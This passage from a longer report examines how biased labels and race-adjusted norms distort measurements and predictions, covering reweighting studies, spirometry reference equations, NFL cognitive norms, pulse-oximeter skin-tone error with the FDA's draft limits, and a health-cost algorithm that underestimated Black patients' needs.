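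A developer who knows which group has the faulty labels can do better. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes reweighting only B's recorded cases until B's rate matches A's. If the records show 200 cases per 1,000 people in A and 100 in B, each of B's cases gets a weight of 2.25. This restores B's true rate only if A's records are complete and the groups fall ill equally often. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also derives corrective weights, which likewise depend on an assumption about how the recorded label differs from an unbiased one.

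Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm that reweighing does when the labels are right. They simulated data with a set true rate for each group, trained models with and without the weights, and repeated this 3,000 times. The worst results were for a minority that made up 20% of the data and had a rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighing added 6 percentage points to the share of this group's cases that the model missed, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members.

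The models had improved on the usual fairness measure because the two groups' miss rates were closer together, but about three-quarters of that improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would have seen a fairer model with almost no loss of accuracy. The pattern held for six types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks.

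Ionescu and colleagues point out that the effect could be the opposite for postpartum depression. Women from ethnic minorities in the US are less likely to be screened or treated for it, so their recorded rate may be too low. Reweighing would then raise the group's predicted risk and might correct part of the error.

### Too few records or wrong records

When a model does badly for a small group, people often recommend collecting more of the group's data or giving its existing records more weight, on the assumption that the problem is too little data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this assumption by damaging seven datasets in two separate ways. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept everyone but relabelled some of the group's positive cases as negative. They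 then tested each model on unaltered data.

The table gives the gap between the groups, in percentage points, in the share of true positive cases that the model found.

| What the model predicts, and the groups compared | Original data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | 80% of positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
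| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Removing four-fifths of the group made little difference, probably because the same features predicted the outcome in both groups. Wrong labels did much more damage, especially where the other features made it easy to infer a person's group. The model could then learn to reproduce the false negatives for that group in particular.

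Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two problems. In six of eight comparisons with 20% of positives relabelled, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of the training data altogether than when it was included. They conclude that adding a group's data without checking its labels can harm that group. This part of the evidence is weak, because the difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one of the six. The experiment also treats the original labels as the truth, even the arrests in the COMPAS dataset.

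Still, giving a mislabelled group more weight increases the influence of its errors, just as collecting more mislabelled records would. An auditor should ask for evidence about label quality before accepting scarcity as the reason for upweighting. Sampling can also matter even though removing people had a small effect, because an estimate of an overall rate, like the 14% above, depends directly on the mix of groups.

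### Lung function: an average of four groups

Weights can also define what counts as normal. In spirometry, a lung function test, a patient blows hard into a machine that records how much air comes out in the first second (FEV1) and in the whole breath (FVC). Taller people have larger lungs, so doctors compare the result with the value that a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. By convention, they treat a result below the 5th percentile for healthy people as abnormal.

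Until recently the standard equations also used race. The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations in 2012 (GLI-2012) with separate predictions for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. Predicted values for African Americans are 10–15% lower than for white people, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. A Black patient can therefore blow out less air than a white patient of the same age, sex and height and receive the same assessment.

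In 2022 the Initiative introduced GLI-Global, a single set of equations with no race term. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) presents the equations, which the researchers derived by reanalysing the original GLI data with inverse-probability weights. The American Thoracic Society and its European counterpart now recommend GLI-Global for all patients.

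*Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* (Graham, Marcoux and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights applied to data from about 74,000 healthy people in 43 countries. Of these people, 77.4% are of European ancestry, 11.1% Southeast Asian, 6.7% Northeast Asian and 4.8% African American. The weights give each group the same total influence, so they describe a population in which each group makes up a quarter. No hospital serves such a population. The calculation is the same as in post-stratification, except that the developers chose the population shares instead of counting them. Equal influence is defensible, but it makes the norm depend on how the researchers drew the categories. If they had merged the two Asian groups, each group would have counted for a third.

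The weights also contain an error. The developers gave each group one weight per sex for all ages, but the mix of groups in the data varies with age, so the European share of the weighted data rises as adults get older. Graham and colleagues found that, as a result, GLI-Global predicts a larger FVC for women over 78 and men over 91 than GLI-2012 predicts for any of the four groups. An average of the four groups' predictions can't be larger than all of them, so this is a mistake whatever one thinks about race in medicine.

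Separate weights for each age band would reduce the error, but that requires people from each group in every band. The data include no Northeast Asian children under ten, and a single man in his nineties accounts for a spike in the Northeast Asian group's influence at ages 90 to 95.

Graham and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of using the GLI-2012 category for people of other or mixed ancestry, which averages the four groups' predictions at each age.

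### What the new norm changes

Projections from a national health survey suggest that switching norms from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. One common finding, low lung volume without blocked airways, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found a similar pattern in patients' test results, where the new equations gave 22.8% of Black patients a more severe grade and 19.3% of white patients a milder one.

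These grades affect disability payments and job eligibility. Annual disability payments could rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. About 754,000 Black adults could lose their eligibility for firefighting, while 1.27 million white adults could gain it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates.

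None of this shows which norm is more accurate. An obvious test is how well a patient's score under each norm predicts health outcomes, but the two norms perform almost equally. Their AUCs differed by at most about 0.01 across a range of outcomes, including symptoms, new disease and death.

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows why this test can't settle the matter. It adds a deliberately absurd norm that predicts the same FEV1 for everybody, regardless of age, sex or height. Among people with a history of smoking, lung disease or symptoms, this norm predicted death within ten years much better than either real norm, with an AUC of 0.787 against 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. FEV1 falls with age and older people are more likely to die, so a score that doesn't adjust for age predicts death partly by reflecting age. Its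 better predictions don't show that a healthy 80-year-old should have the same FEV1 as a 25-year-old.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite several studies in which Black and white people with the same measured lung volume had the same risk of death. A race-specific norm such as GLI-2012 gives them different scores despite that equal risk. This counts against GLI-2012 if a doctor wants the score to convey prognosis, and evidence can settle whether the risks are equal.

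### Whom to compare a patient with

Doctors also use a norm to estimate how much air a patient would blow if healthy, which nobody can observe in someone who is ill. "Healthy" could refer to healthy people who have lived in similar conditions, including any polluted air or poor nutrition in childhood, or to the lungs the patient would have had without those disadvantages. Under the second meaning, a doctor using a norm based on healthy Black Americans may mistake damage for normal lung function.

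Adibi and Sadatsafavi worked out where GLI-Global falls between these two meanings by measuring how far it moves the prediction for a Black adult from the GLI-2012 value for Black people towards the value for white people. It moves the prediction 62% of the way. Using GLI-Global therefore amounts to assuming that harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap, although its developers never set out to estimate that figure. An earlier study by Adibi and others estimated that social conditions explain 26.3% of the gap.

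Suppose the GLI-2012 prediction is 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.5 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. A Black patient blows 3.0 litres, and the clinic treats any result below 80% of the predicted value as impaired.

| Norm | Predicted value | Patient's result as a share of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLI-2012, Black | 3.50 litres | 86% | Normal |
| Exposures explain 26.3% of the gap | 3.63 litres | 83% | Normal |
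| GLI-Global (62% of the gap) | 3.81 litres | 79% | Impaired |
| GLI-2012, white | 4.00 litres | 75% | Impaired |

If the target is lung function without the extra exposures, and if 26.3% is right, the increase from 3.50 to 3.81 litres is a mixed adjustment. The first 0.13 litres correct the norm, and the other 0.18 need a different reason, such as a judgement that missing lung disease in Black patients is worse than a false alarm. If the target is lung function among healthy people in similar conditions, the evidence about exposures supports none of the increase.

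But the 26.3% is itself uncertain. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, looked for individual characteristics that could replace the race term, using data on about 160,000 healthy adults in Britain and the US. Current exposures, such as household smoke and fine particles, explained almost none of the racial differences. But they note that measuring exposure once in adulthood may miss the effects of lifetime exposure, especially in childhood, when the lungs are developing.

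Body shape explained more. Sitting height captures whether people of the same height have longer legs or longer trunks. It accounted for 26% of the gap in FVC between Black and white adults in the US data, but only 8% in the British data. *A Race-neutral Approach* had found that sitting height did not explain the group differences in an older US survey. Shah and colleagues attribute their larger effect to bigger datasets and more flexible models.

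For Black participants, an equation that used sitting height and waist circumference but not race had an average error 24% lower than GLI-Global's in the US data and 13% lower in the British data. Adding race to that equation reduced the error by only 0.9% in the US data but by 40% in the British data, which means that race was a proxy there for something the researchers hadn't measured.

Replacing race with measurements of the individual is the most promising way to make the norm more accurate, but researchers still have to choose a comparison group. Poor nutrition in childhood can affect a person's build, and weight gain can reduce lung volume, so an equation that adjusts for body shape may also treat some harm as normal. Shah and colleagues add that some participants they classed as healthy may have had undetected disease. A lower prediction error in such a group shows that the equation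 describes its members well, but it doesn't show that their lungs are healthy.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. In 1978 US regulators required a race adjustment in lung tests for cotton workers, to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants with healthy lungs. The same adjustment in a clinic can delay a diagnosis. Neither norm fits firefighting well, because what matters is whether the applicant can do the work, and a direct test of physical performance would measure that better.

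People affected by the choice of lung equations disagree about it. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries that Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe, 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged ones. In a separate survey of 66 US lung specialists, 64% preferred the averaged ones. Such surveys are evidence about which comparison people would accept, but not about how well either equation measures anything.

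### Cognitive norms in the NFL settlement

The same problem arose in the National Football League's concussion settlement, where the choice of norm determined who was paid. The settlement compensates retired American football players who develop dementia, among other conditions. Few had taken suitable cognitive tests before their careers, so examiners estimated each man's earlier ability from norms for people of similar background. The norms in common use adjusted for race and assumed lower average scores for Black people.

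Suppose, using invented numbers, that the norm expects a score of 50 from a white player and 45 from a Black player of the same age and education, and that a player qualifies if he scores at least 15 points below expectation. If both men score 33, the white player is 17 points below expectation and qualifies, while the Black player is 12 points below and does not. If both would have scored 50 before their careers, the Black player has also lost 17 points, but the race term reduces his measured loss to 12.

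Two retired Black players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued over these norms in 2020. In 2021 the league and the players' lawyers agreed to stop using race, and a court approved the new rules in 2022.

The goal is to measure decline from the player's own earlier level, so which norm estimates that level better is a factual question. School records or test results from a player's youth could help answer it. A race term might reduce the average error in the general population, where it can act as a proxy for differences in schooling, and still be wrong for professional players, most of whom went to college. But even a norm that was right on average would deny compensation to some Black players with a real decline, because it would underestimate their earlier ability. Whether a compensation scheme should let its uncertainty harm those players is a question of fairness, and dropping the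 race term was a defensible answer even without proof that the new norms are more accurate.

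## Checking corrected measurements: pulse oximetry

A laboratory can measure blood oxygen directly, so estimates of it are easier to audit than estimates of things nobody can observe, such as how well a sick patient's lungs would work without the disease or how a retired player would have scored before his career. The target is arterial oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. A pulse oximeter estimates it with a clip on the patient's finger, and a blood sample from an artery provides the reference standard.

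The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger and detects how much comes out. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin that doesn't. Skin and bone also absorb light, but the amount is nearly constant, whereas each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger and dims the light slightly. The device compares the pulsing part of each signal with the steady part:

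R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

To convert R into a saturation, manufacturers lower the oxygen that healthy volunteers breathe, take blood samples and fit a curve. A common textbook approximation is:

saturation = 110 − 25 × R

An R of 0.88 therefore gives 88%, and an R of 0.72 gives 92%.

Dividing by the steady signal doesn't fully cancel the effect of melanin, the skin's pigment. It would if melanin blocked the same share of light throughout the pulse. But melanin absorbs red light more strongly than infrared, and each light source emits a band of wavelengths, so pigment can alter the mix of wavelengths that reaches the blood. Melanin also weakens the signal. If these effects lower R from 0.88 to 0.72, the device displays 92% for a patient whose saturation is 88%. A curve fitted mostly to light-skinned volunteers won't correct for this.

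A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter shines light through a blood sample, so skin can't affect the result. But drawing arterial blood is invasive, and doctors do it mainly for sicker patients.

### Hidden hypoxaemia

Sjoding and colleagues (2020) used hospital records to find out how often oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen. They defined hidden hypoxaemia as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. They compared each oximeter reading with a direct laboratory measurement of saturation in blood taken within ten minutes of the reading. The two cohorts were inpatients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital from January to July 2020 and intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

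| Cohort | Patients | Hidden hypoxaemia, Black patients | Hidden hypoxaemia, white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 276 Black, 1,333 white | 11.7% (88 of 749 readings) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| 178 hospitals | 1,050 Black, 7,342 white | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly changed the Michigan figures. The readings also distinguished low saturations from adequate ones less well in Black patients (AUC 0.84) than in white patients (AUC 0.89).

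*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled readings from several manufacturers. The objection is sound however well Masimo's own products perform, because a hospital can't learn from a pooled average how well its own oximeter model works.

Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the error but not its size. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of measurements. Oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 3.5 percentage points in white children and 4.3 in Black children, and hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 5.8% of readings from white children and 9.6% from Black children. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* reports that Crooks and colleagues studied Covid-19 patients with a true saturation of 85% to 89% and found average overestimates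 of 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in white patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found a larger average error and more scatter among Black patients in US veterans' hospitals.

The consequences for treatment are harder to measure. AHRQ PSNet's *Racial bias in pulse oximetry measurement* describes research in the Johns Hopkins Health System in which Asian, Black and Hispanic patients were more likely to have inaccurate readings, which could lead doctors to diagnose respiratory disease late or not at all. In another analysis of hospital records, patients with hidden hypoxaemia looked about as ill as others at first but later had more organ failure and more deaths. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence for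 a firm conclusion about racial differences in these harms, and only suggestive evidence that Black patients with hidden hypoxaemia receive poorer treatment than white patients who also have it.

### Measuring skin directly

Most of these studies used the race in a patient's record as a stand-in for skin colour, though people of the same recorded race vary widely in pigment. Race may also be associated with other causes of error, such as poor circulation. Laboratory studies isolate the effect of pigment better. Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters overestimated saturation in healthy dark-skinned volunteers, and they later found that the error was largest when true saturation was below 80%.

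In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began funding two hospital studies that measure skin pigment objectively and take oximeter and blood measurements at the same time. According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, the studies are meant to overcome the limitations of earlier hospital research. The University of California San Francisco is studying adults and Stanford University is studying children. Both teams are also examining the effect of weak blood flow.

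In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows a fall in oxygen saturation of at least 4 percentage points. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham compared this count with airflow measurements in two long-running US cohorts. The share of airflow disturbances that met this threshold was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other.

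An error that grows as saturation falls, as Bickler and colleagues observed, could hide events even when the average error is small. Suppose an oximeter reads 1 point too high at 95% and 2 points too high at 91%. When saturation falls from 95% to 91%, the display falls from 96% to 93%, only 3 points, and the clinic doesn't count the event. A constant error could not cause this. If the oximeter always read 2 points too high, the display would fall from 97% to 93%, which is still 4 points.

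Azarbarzin and colleagues had no arterial samples from these events, so the oxygen levels of Black participants might really have fallen less. Their evidence against this is indirect. Scores based on heart-rate response showed no comparable racial difference. Among Black participants, these scores were associated with later cardiovascular events or death, but the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with those outcomes. Measurement error is therefore a plausible explanation, but blood samples would be needed to establish it.

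### One reading, four remedies

Suppose a hospital gives oxygen to any patient whose oximeter shows 90% or less. Four patients, three of them Black, all have a reading of 92%. Suppose also that pigment raises the reading by 4 points in dark skin and 1 point in lighter skin, and that poor circulation lowers the third patient's reading by 3 points. The three Black patients are representative of all Black patients at the hospital, so oximeters overestimate that group's oxygen levels by 2 points on average.

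| Patient | True saturation | Original reading | Redesigned sensor | Corrected for measured pigment | Race average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, dark skin | 88% | 92% | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Black, lighter skin | 91% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Black, dark skin, poor circulation | 91% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Another race, dark skin | 88% | 92% | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| Patients who need oxygen but don't get it | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
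| Patients who get oxygen needlessly | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The redesigned sensor removes three-quarters of the pigment error and works even when circulation is poor. Its readings are still slightly wrong, but all four patients get the right treatment. A manufacturer might achieve similar results by adding wavelengths, improving the signal processing or fitting the curve to volunteers with a wider range of skin tones. Recalibration alone would help less if pigment and circulation can produce the same R in patients with different saturations, because a single curve would give those patients the same reading.

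Correcting for measured pigment subtracts 4 points from the readings of dark-skinned patients and 1 point from the reading of the patient with lighter skin. This fixes three readings but makes the third patient's worse, since pigment was only one of two errors and the other had nearly cancelled it. The correction also requires someone to measure skin colour. One measure is the individual typology angle, which a colour meter calculates from the skin's lightness (L*) and its position on a blue–yellow scale (b*):

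angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

With a lightness of 30 and a b* of 10, the angle is about −63°, which indicates very dark skin. The right place to measure is where the light enters, because fingertip skin can differ greatly from forehead skin.

Subtracting the race average brings the average error among the three Black patients to zero, with the first reading 2 points too high and the other two each 1 point too low. Two patients get oxygen needlessly, including one whose skin is lighter than the group's average. The dark-skinned patient of another race gets no correction and no oxygen. The average size of the error among the Black patients falls from 2 points to 1.3, so the subtraction is an accuracy-restoring correction for that group. But it is a poor one when the hospital could measure pigment instead.

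The last remedy leaves the readings alone and raises the cut-off to 92%. All four patients then get oxygen, so the hospital misses nobody but treats two people needlessly. Raising the cut-off only for Black patients would lead to the same decisions as subtracting 2 points from their readings. Azarbarzin and colleagues say they don't propose different diagnostic thresholds by race and instead want accurate measurements for everyone.

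Real readings scatter much more than those in this example. In the children's study, the standard deviation of the error was 5.0 points in both groups, though some of this scatter reflects real changes in the few minutes between the two measurements. If the errors follow a bell curve, subtracting 4.3 points from every Black child's reading removes the average error but leaves about one reading in six more than 5 points too high. Subtracting only the racial difference of 0.8 points would give both groups the same average error, but their readings would still average 3.5 points too high. An auditor who checked only the gap between groups would therefore approve a correction that left most of the error in place.

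Scatter can also differ between groups. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* gives figures from Burnett and colleagues, who examined about 151,000 pairs of measurements. The average error was −0.2 points in white patients, with a standard deviation of 6.3, and +0.6 points in Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1. If both averages were corrected to zero and the errors followed a bell curve, about 19% of Black patients' readings would still be more than 8 points too high, compared with 10% of white patients'. These percentages are rough because a few extreme readings can inflate a standard deviation.

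The AUCs that Sjoding and colleagues reported lead to the same conclusion. Subtracting a constant from every Black patient's reading doesn't change the order of the readings, so the AUC for Black patients would remain 0.84. Raising it requires more information about each patient or a better signal.

### Missed cases and needless oxygen

Blood samples can show which of these remedies brings readings closest to arterial saturation, but not how many patients a hospital should treat needlessly to avoid missing one who needs oxygen.

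*Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* reports figures from Henry and colleagues on this trade-off. When the oximeter showed 92% to 95%, the probability that true saturation was below 88% was 7.6% for Black patients and 4.7% for white patients. If a hospital gave oxygen to everyone in that range, it would treat about 12 Black patients with a true saturation of 88% or more for each one below 88%, compared with about 20 for white patients. At readings of 88% to 91%, 36% of Black patients had a true saturation below 88%, so giving oxygen to everyone in that range would treat fewer than two Black patients at or above 88% for each one below it.

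Too much oxygen can harm some patients, particularly those with certain chronic lung diseases, and supplies can run short. Researchers can estimate these harms and the harm from missed hypoxaemia, but the hospital still has to weigh them and decide whether both groups should have the same cut-off, the same rate of missed cases or the same ratio of needless to necessary treatment. These can't all be equal while the oximeter is less accurate for one group. A more accurate sensor would reduce the conflict, which is a good reason to fix the measurement before debating cut-offs.

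Raising the cut-off is therefore a value-imposing adjustment if the hospital does it because it considers a missed case worse than needless oxygen. The adjustment can be entirely reasonable, but the hospital should describe it as a treatment policy, not as evidence that the oximeter has become more accurate.

### The FDA's proposed limits

The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, issued on 7 January 2025, recommends that manufacturers test devices on at least 150 healthy adults. Testers would lower each person's oxygen level in a controlled way and compare at least 3,000 oximeter readings with blood samples. The participants should not include anyone whose data helped create the device's calibration curve.

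Testers would classify each participant's forehead on the ten-level Monk Skin Tone scale. They would then divide participants into three groups, levels 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, with at least a quarter of participants in each. They would also measure the typology angle, and at least half of the darkest group should have an angle of −50° or below. This stops a manufacturer from filling that group with people who only just qualify. The FDA warns that the Monk scale is not a proxy for race or ethnicity.

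A device would have to satisfy three criteria:

- The overall error, called Arms, must be below 3 points. Testers calculate it by squaring the difference between each reading and the blood sample, averaging the squares and taking the square root.
- The largest difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups must be below 3.5 points when true saturation is 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
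- The same two limits apply to the difference in average error that goes with a 100-degree change in typology angle at the sensor.

The manufacturer must meet each criterion with statistical confidence, so the measured gap has to be comfortably smaller than the limit.

A device could meet the first criterion despite a serious bias. Suppose a quarter of readings come from dark-skinned people and are 3 points too high on average, the rest are right on average, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2 points. Arms is the square root of 4 + 0.25 × 9, or 2.5, which passes. This device would fail the second criterion at saturations above 85% but pass with the same gap at 84%, although an error is most likely to conceal an emergency at low saturations. The looser limit probably reflects what current devices can achieve.

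The group criteria can also miss problems. An oximeter that overestimated everyone's saturation by 2 points, again with a standard deviation of 2, would have an Arms of 2.8 and no difference between groups, so it could meet all three criteria. Nor do the criteria require equal scatter across skin-tone groups. The FDA does recommend that manufacturers submit plots with the groups marked, which would help reviewers notice a difference.

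Even a gap within the limits can matter. Suppose a device shows 92%, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and all true saturations near that reading are equally common. The probability that true saturation is below 88% is about 5% if the average error is zero, and about 15% if the device overestimates by an average of 1.4 points, which is just inside the limit. Setting the limit at 1.5 points rather than 1 or 2 therefore involves a judgement about acceptable harm, cost and what manufacturers can achieve.

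Manufacturers dispute that judgement. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the trade group AdvaMed accused the FDA of demanding more clinical testing without enough justification. AdvaMed and another trade group also argue that the draft departs from the international standard it cites. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) replaced the 2017 edition of that standard on 10 April 2026, but the FDA's proposed laboratory test still refers to the old edition.

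The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only among documents in development. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the FDA intends to publish it if resources permit. Even the final version would contain only recommendations, not binding limits. According to Healthcare Dive, it would not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many sold in pharmacies and online.

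### What new devices have demonstrated

Several manufacturers have won FDA clearance for new oximeters without waiting for the final guidance. Medtronic announced clearance of its Nell-EQ processor in June 2026. The company claims the system uses characteristics of each patient's signal to give more consistent readings across skin tones, and that its clinical studies included the full range of skin tones. The announcement gives no separate error figures for each skin-tone group. Masimo (2026) announced clearance of its smartSET technology in October and called it a breakthrough.

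*Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an Arms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That would be well below the proposed limit of 3%, but a single Arms for all participants doesn't show how much the error differs between groups. If a quarter of readings were 2.5 points too high, the rest were right on average and the standard deviation was 1 point, Arms would still be 1.6%. A hospital should ask Philips for the average error and the scatter in each skin-tone group, at both high and low saturations.

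Clearance doesn't answer that question either, because the process that Medtronic and Philips used requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, not that it meets the limits in the FDA's draft. Buyers also need evidence from hospital patients, since healthy volunteers rarely have the circulation problems that disturb readings in intensive care.

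### When a risk score uses the reading

Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026) warn in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* that AI models may carry forward and amplify pulse oximeter errors when dark-skinned patients are underrepresented in their training data.

Suppose a hospital score predicts a 4% risk of deterioration at a saturation of 92% and adds 2 percentage points for each point of saturation below that. The developers fitted it mostly to light-skinned patients, whose readings were accurate. The first patient in the table has a true saturation of 88%, which corresponds to a risk of 12%, but the oximeter shows 92%, so the predicted risk is 4%. If the hospital sends a doctor to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it won't send one to this patient.

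Treatment records can compound the error. If nurses give less oxygen because the reading looks safe, a model that treats oxygen therapy as a sign of severe illness will lower the patient's predicted risk again.

Whether an auditor can detect the problem depends on the label. If the score predicts death, it will underestimate deaths among dark-skinned patients, and a calibration check by skin tone can reveal this. If the score predicts low oxygen and the label comes from the same oximeters, the readings and the label share the error. The score can then look well calibrated, like the diabetes model trained on recorded diagnoses, and more records from dark-skinned patients would not help.

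The developers might add a race term, using race as a stand-in for the quality of the reading. In the example, the average overestimate of 2 points lowers Black patients' predicted risk by 4 percentage points, so a term that added 4 points would correct the group's average. The term would leave the same individual errors as subtracting 2 points from the readings, and it could become wrong when the hospital buys better oximeters. If a new device correctly shows 88% for the first patient, the score calculates a risk of 12% and the race term raises it to 16%. The hospital would need to refit the score when it replaces the devices, and the auditor should check which oximeters produced the training data and which produce the current readings.

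## Checking a replaced label when better data exist: health cost and health need

A replaced label is harder to judge than a pulse oximeter reading. An oximeter and a blood sample measure the same quantity, so when they disagree, one of them is wrong, but the old label and the new one may record different things. In the best-documented case, a commercial score that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care used predicted medical costs as a measure of need.

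Care-management programmes give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use software to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, these tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a large academic hospital's use of one of the most common tools. The paper did not name the tool, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product.

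The tool takes a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, and predicts the patient's total medical spending in the next year. Race is not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th, it asked their primary-care doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all of them insured. They could therefore compare each score with the patient's later spending and illness.

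### Accurate about cost, inaccurate about illness

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score differed in cost by only 3–4%, so the score was well calibrated for its label, cost, in both groups. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

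This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, and among those with the same specific conditions it cost $1,144 less. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible causes, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system.

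This would not have shown up in a comparison of average spending. Spending on Black patients was on average 12% higher than on white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but Black patients had 58% more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

A better cost model would not have helped. Suppose a health system spends $10,000 per condition on white patients and $8,000 on Black patients. A perfect prediction of $40,000 then means four conditions in a white patient and five in a Black patient. Improving the predictions can even widen this gap in illness. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) found this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* when they added race to a cost model.

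UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, but the tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

The company also called the score "just one of many data elements", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Judging by enrolment, doctors made little use of the other elements to find sicker patients whom the score ranked too low. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, at its actual enrolment rate for that band, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band.

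### The simulation and the experiment

The study's most often quoted result, an estimate of how removing the bias would change the share of Black patients, comes from a simulation. Among patients above the 97th percentile of the original score, 17.7% were Black. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above this cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected to 46.5%.

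The simulation shows how unequally the cut-off treated equally ill people. But it used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of the effect of a new label.

A separate experiment tested that. The researchers trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the hospital's data, but gave each a different label to predict. None used race as an input. The table shows results for the patients in the remaining third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

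| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all emergency and hospital costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

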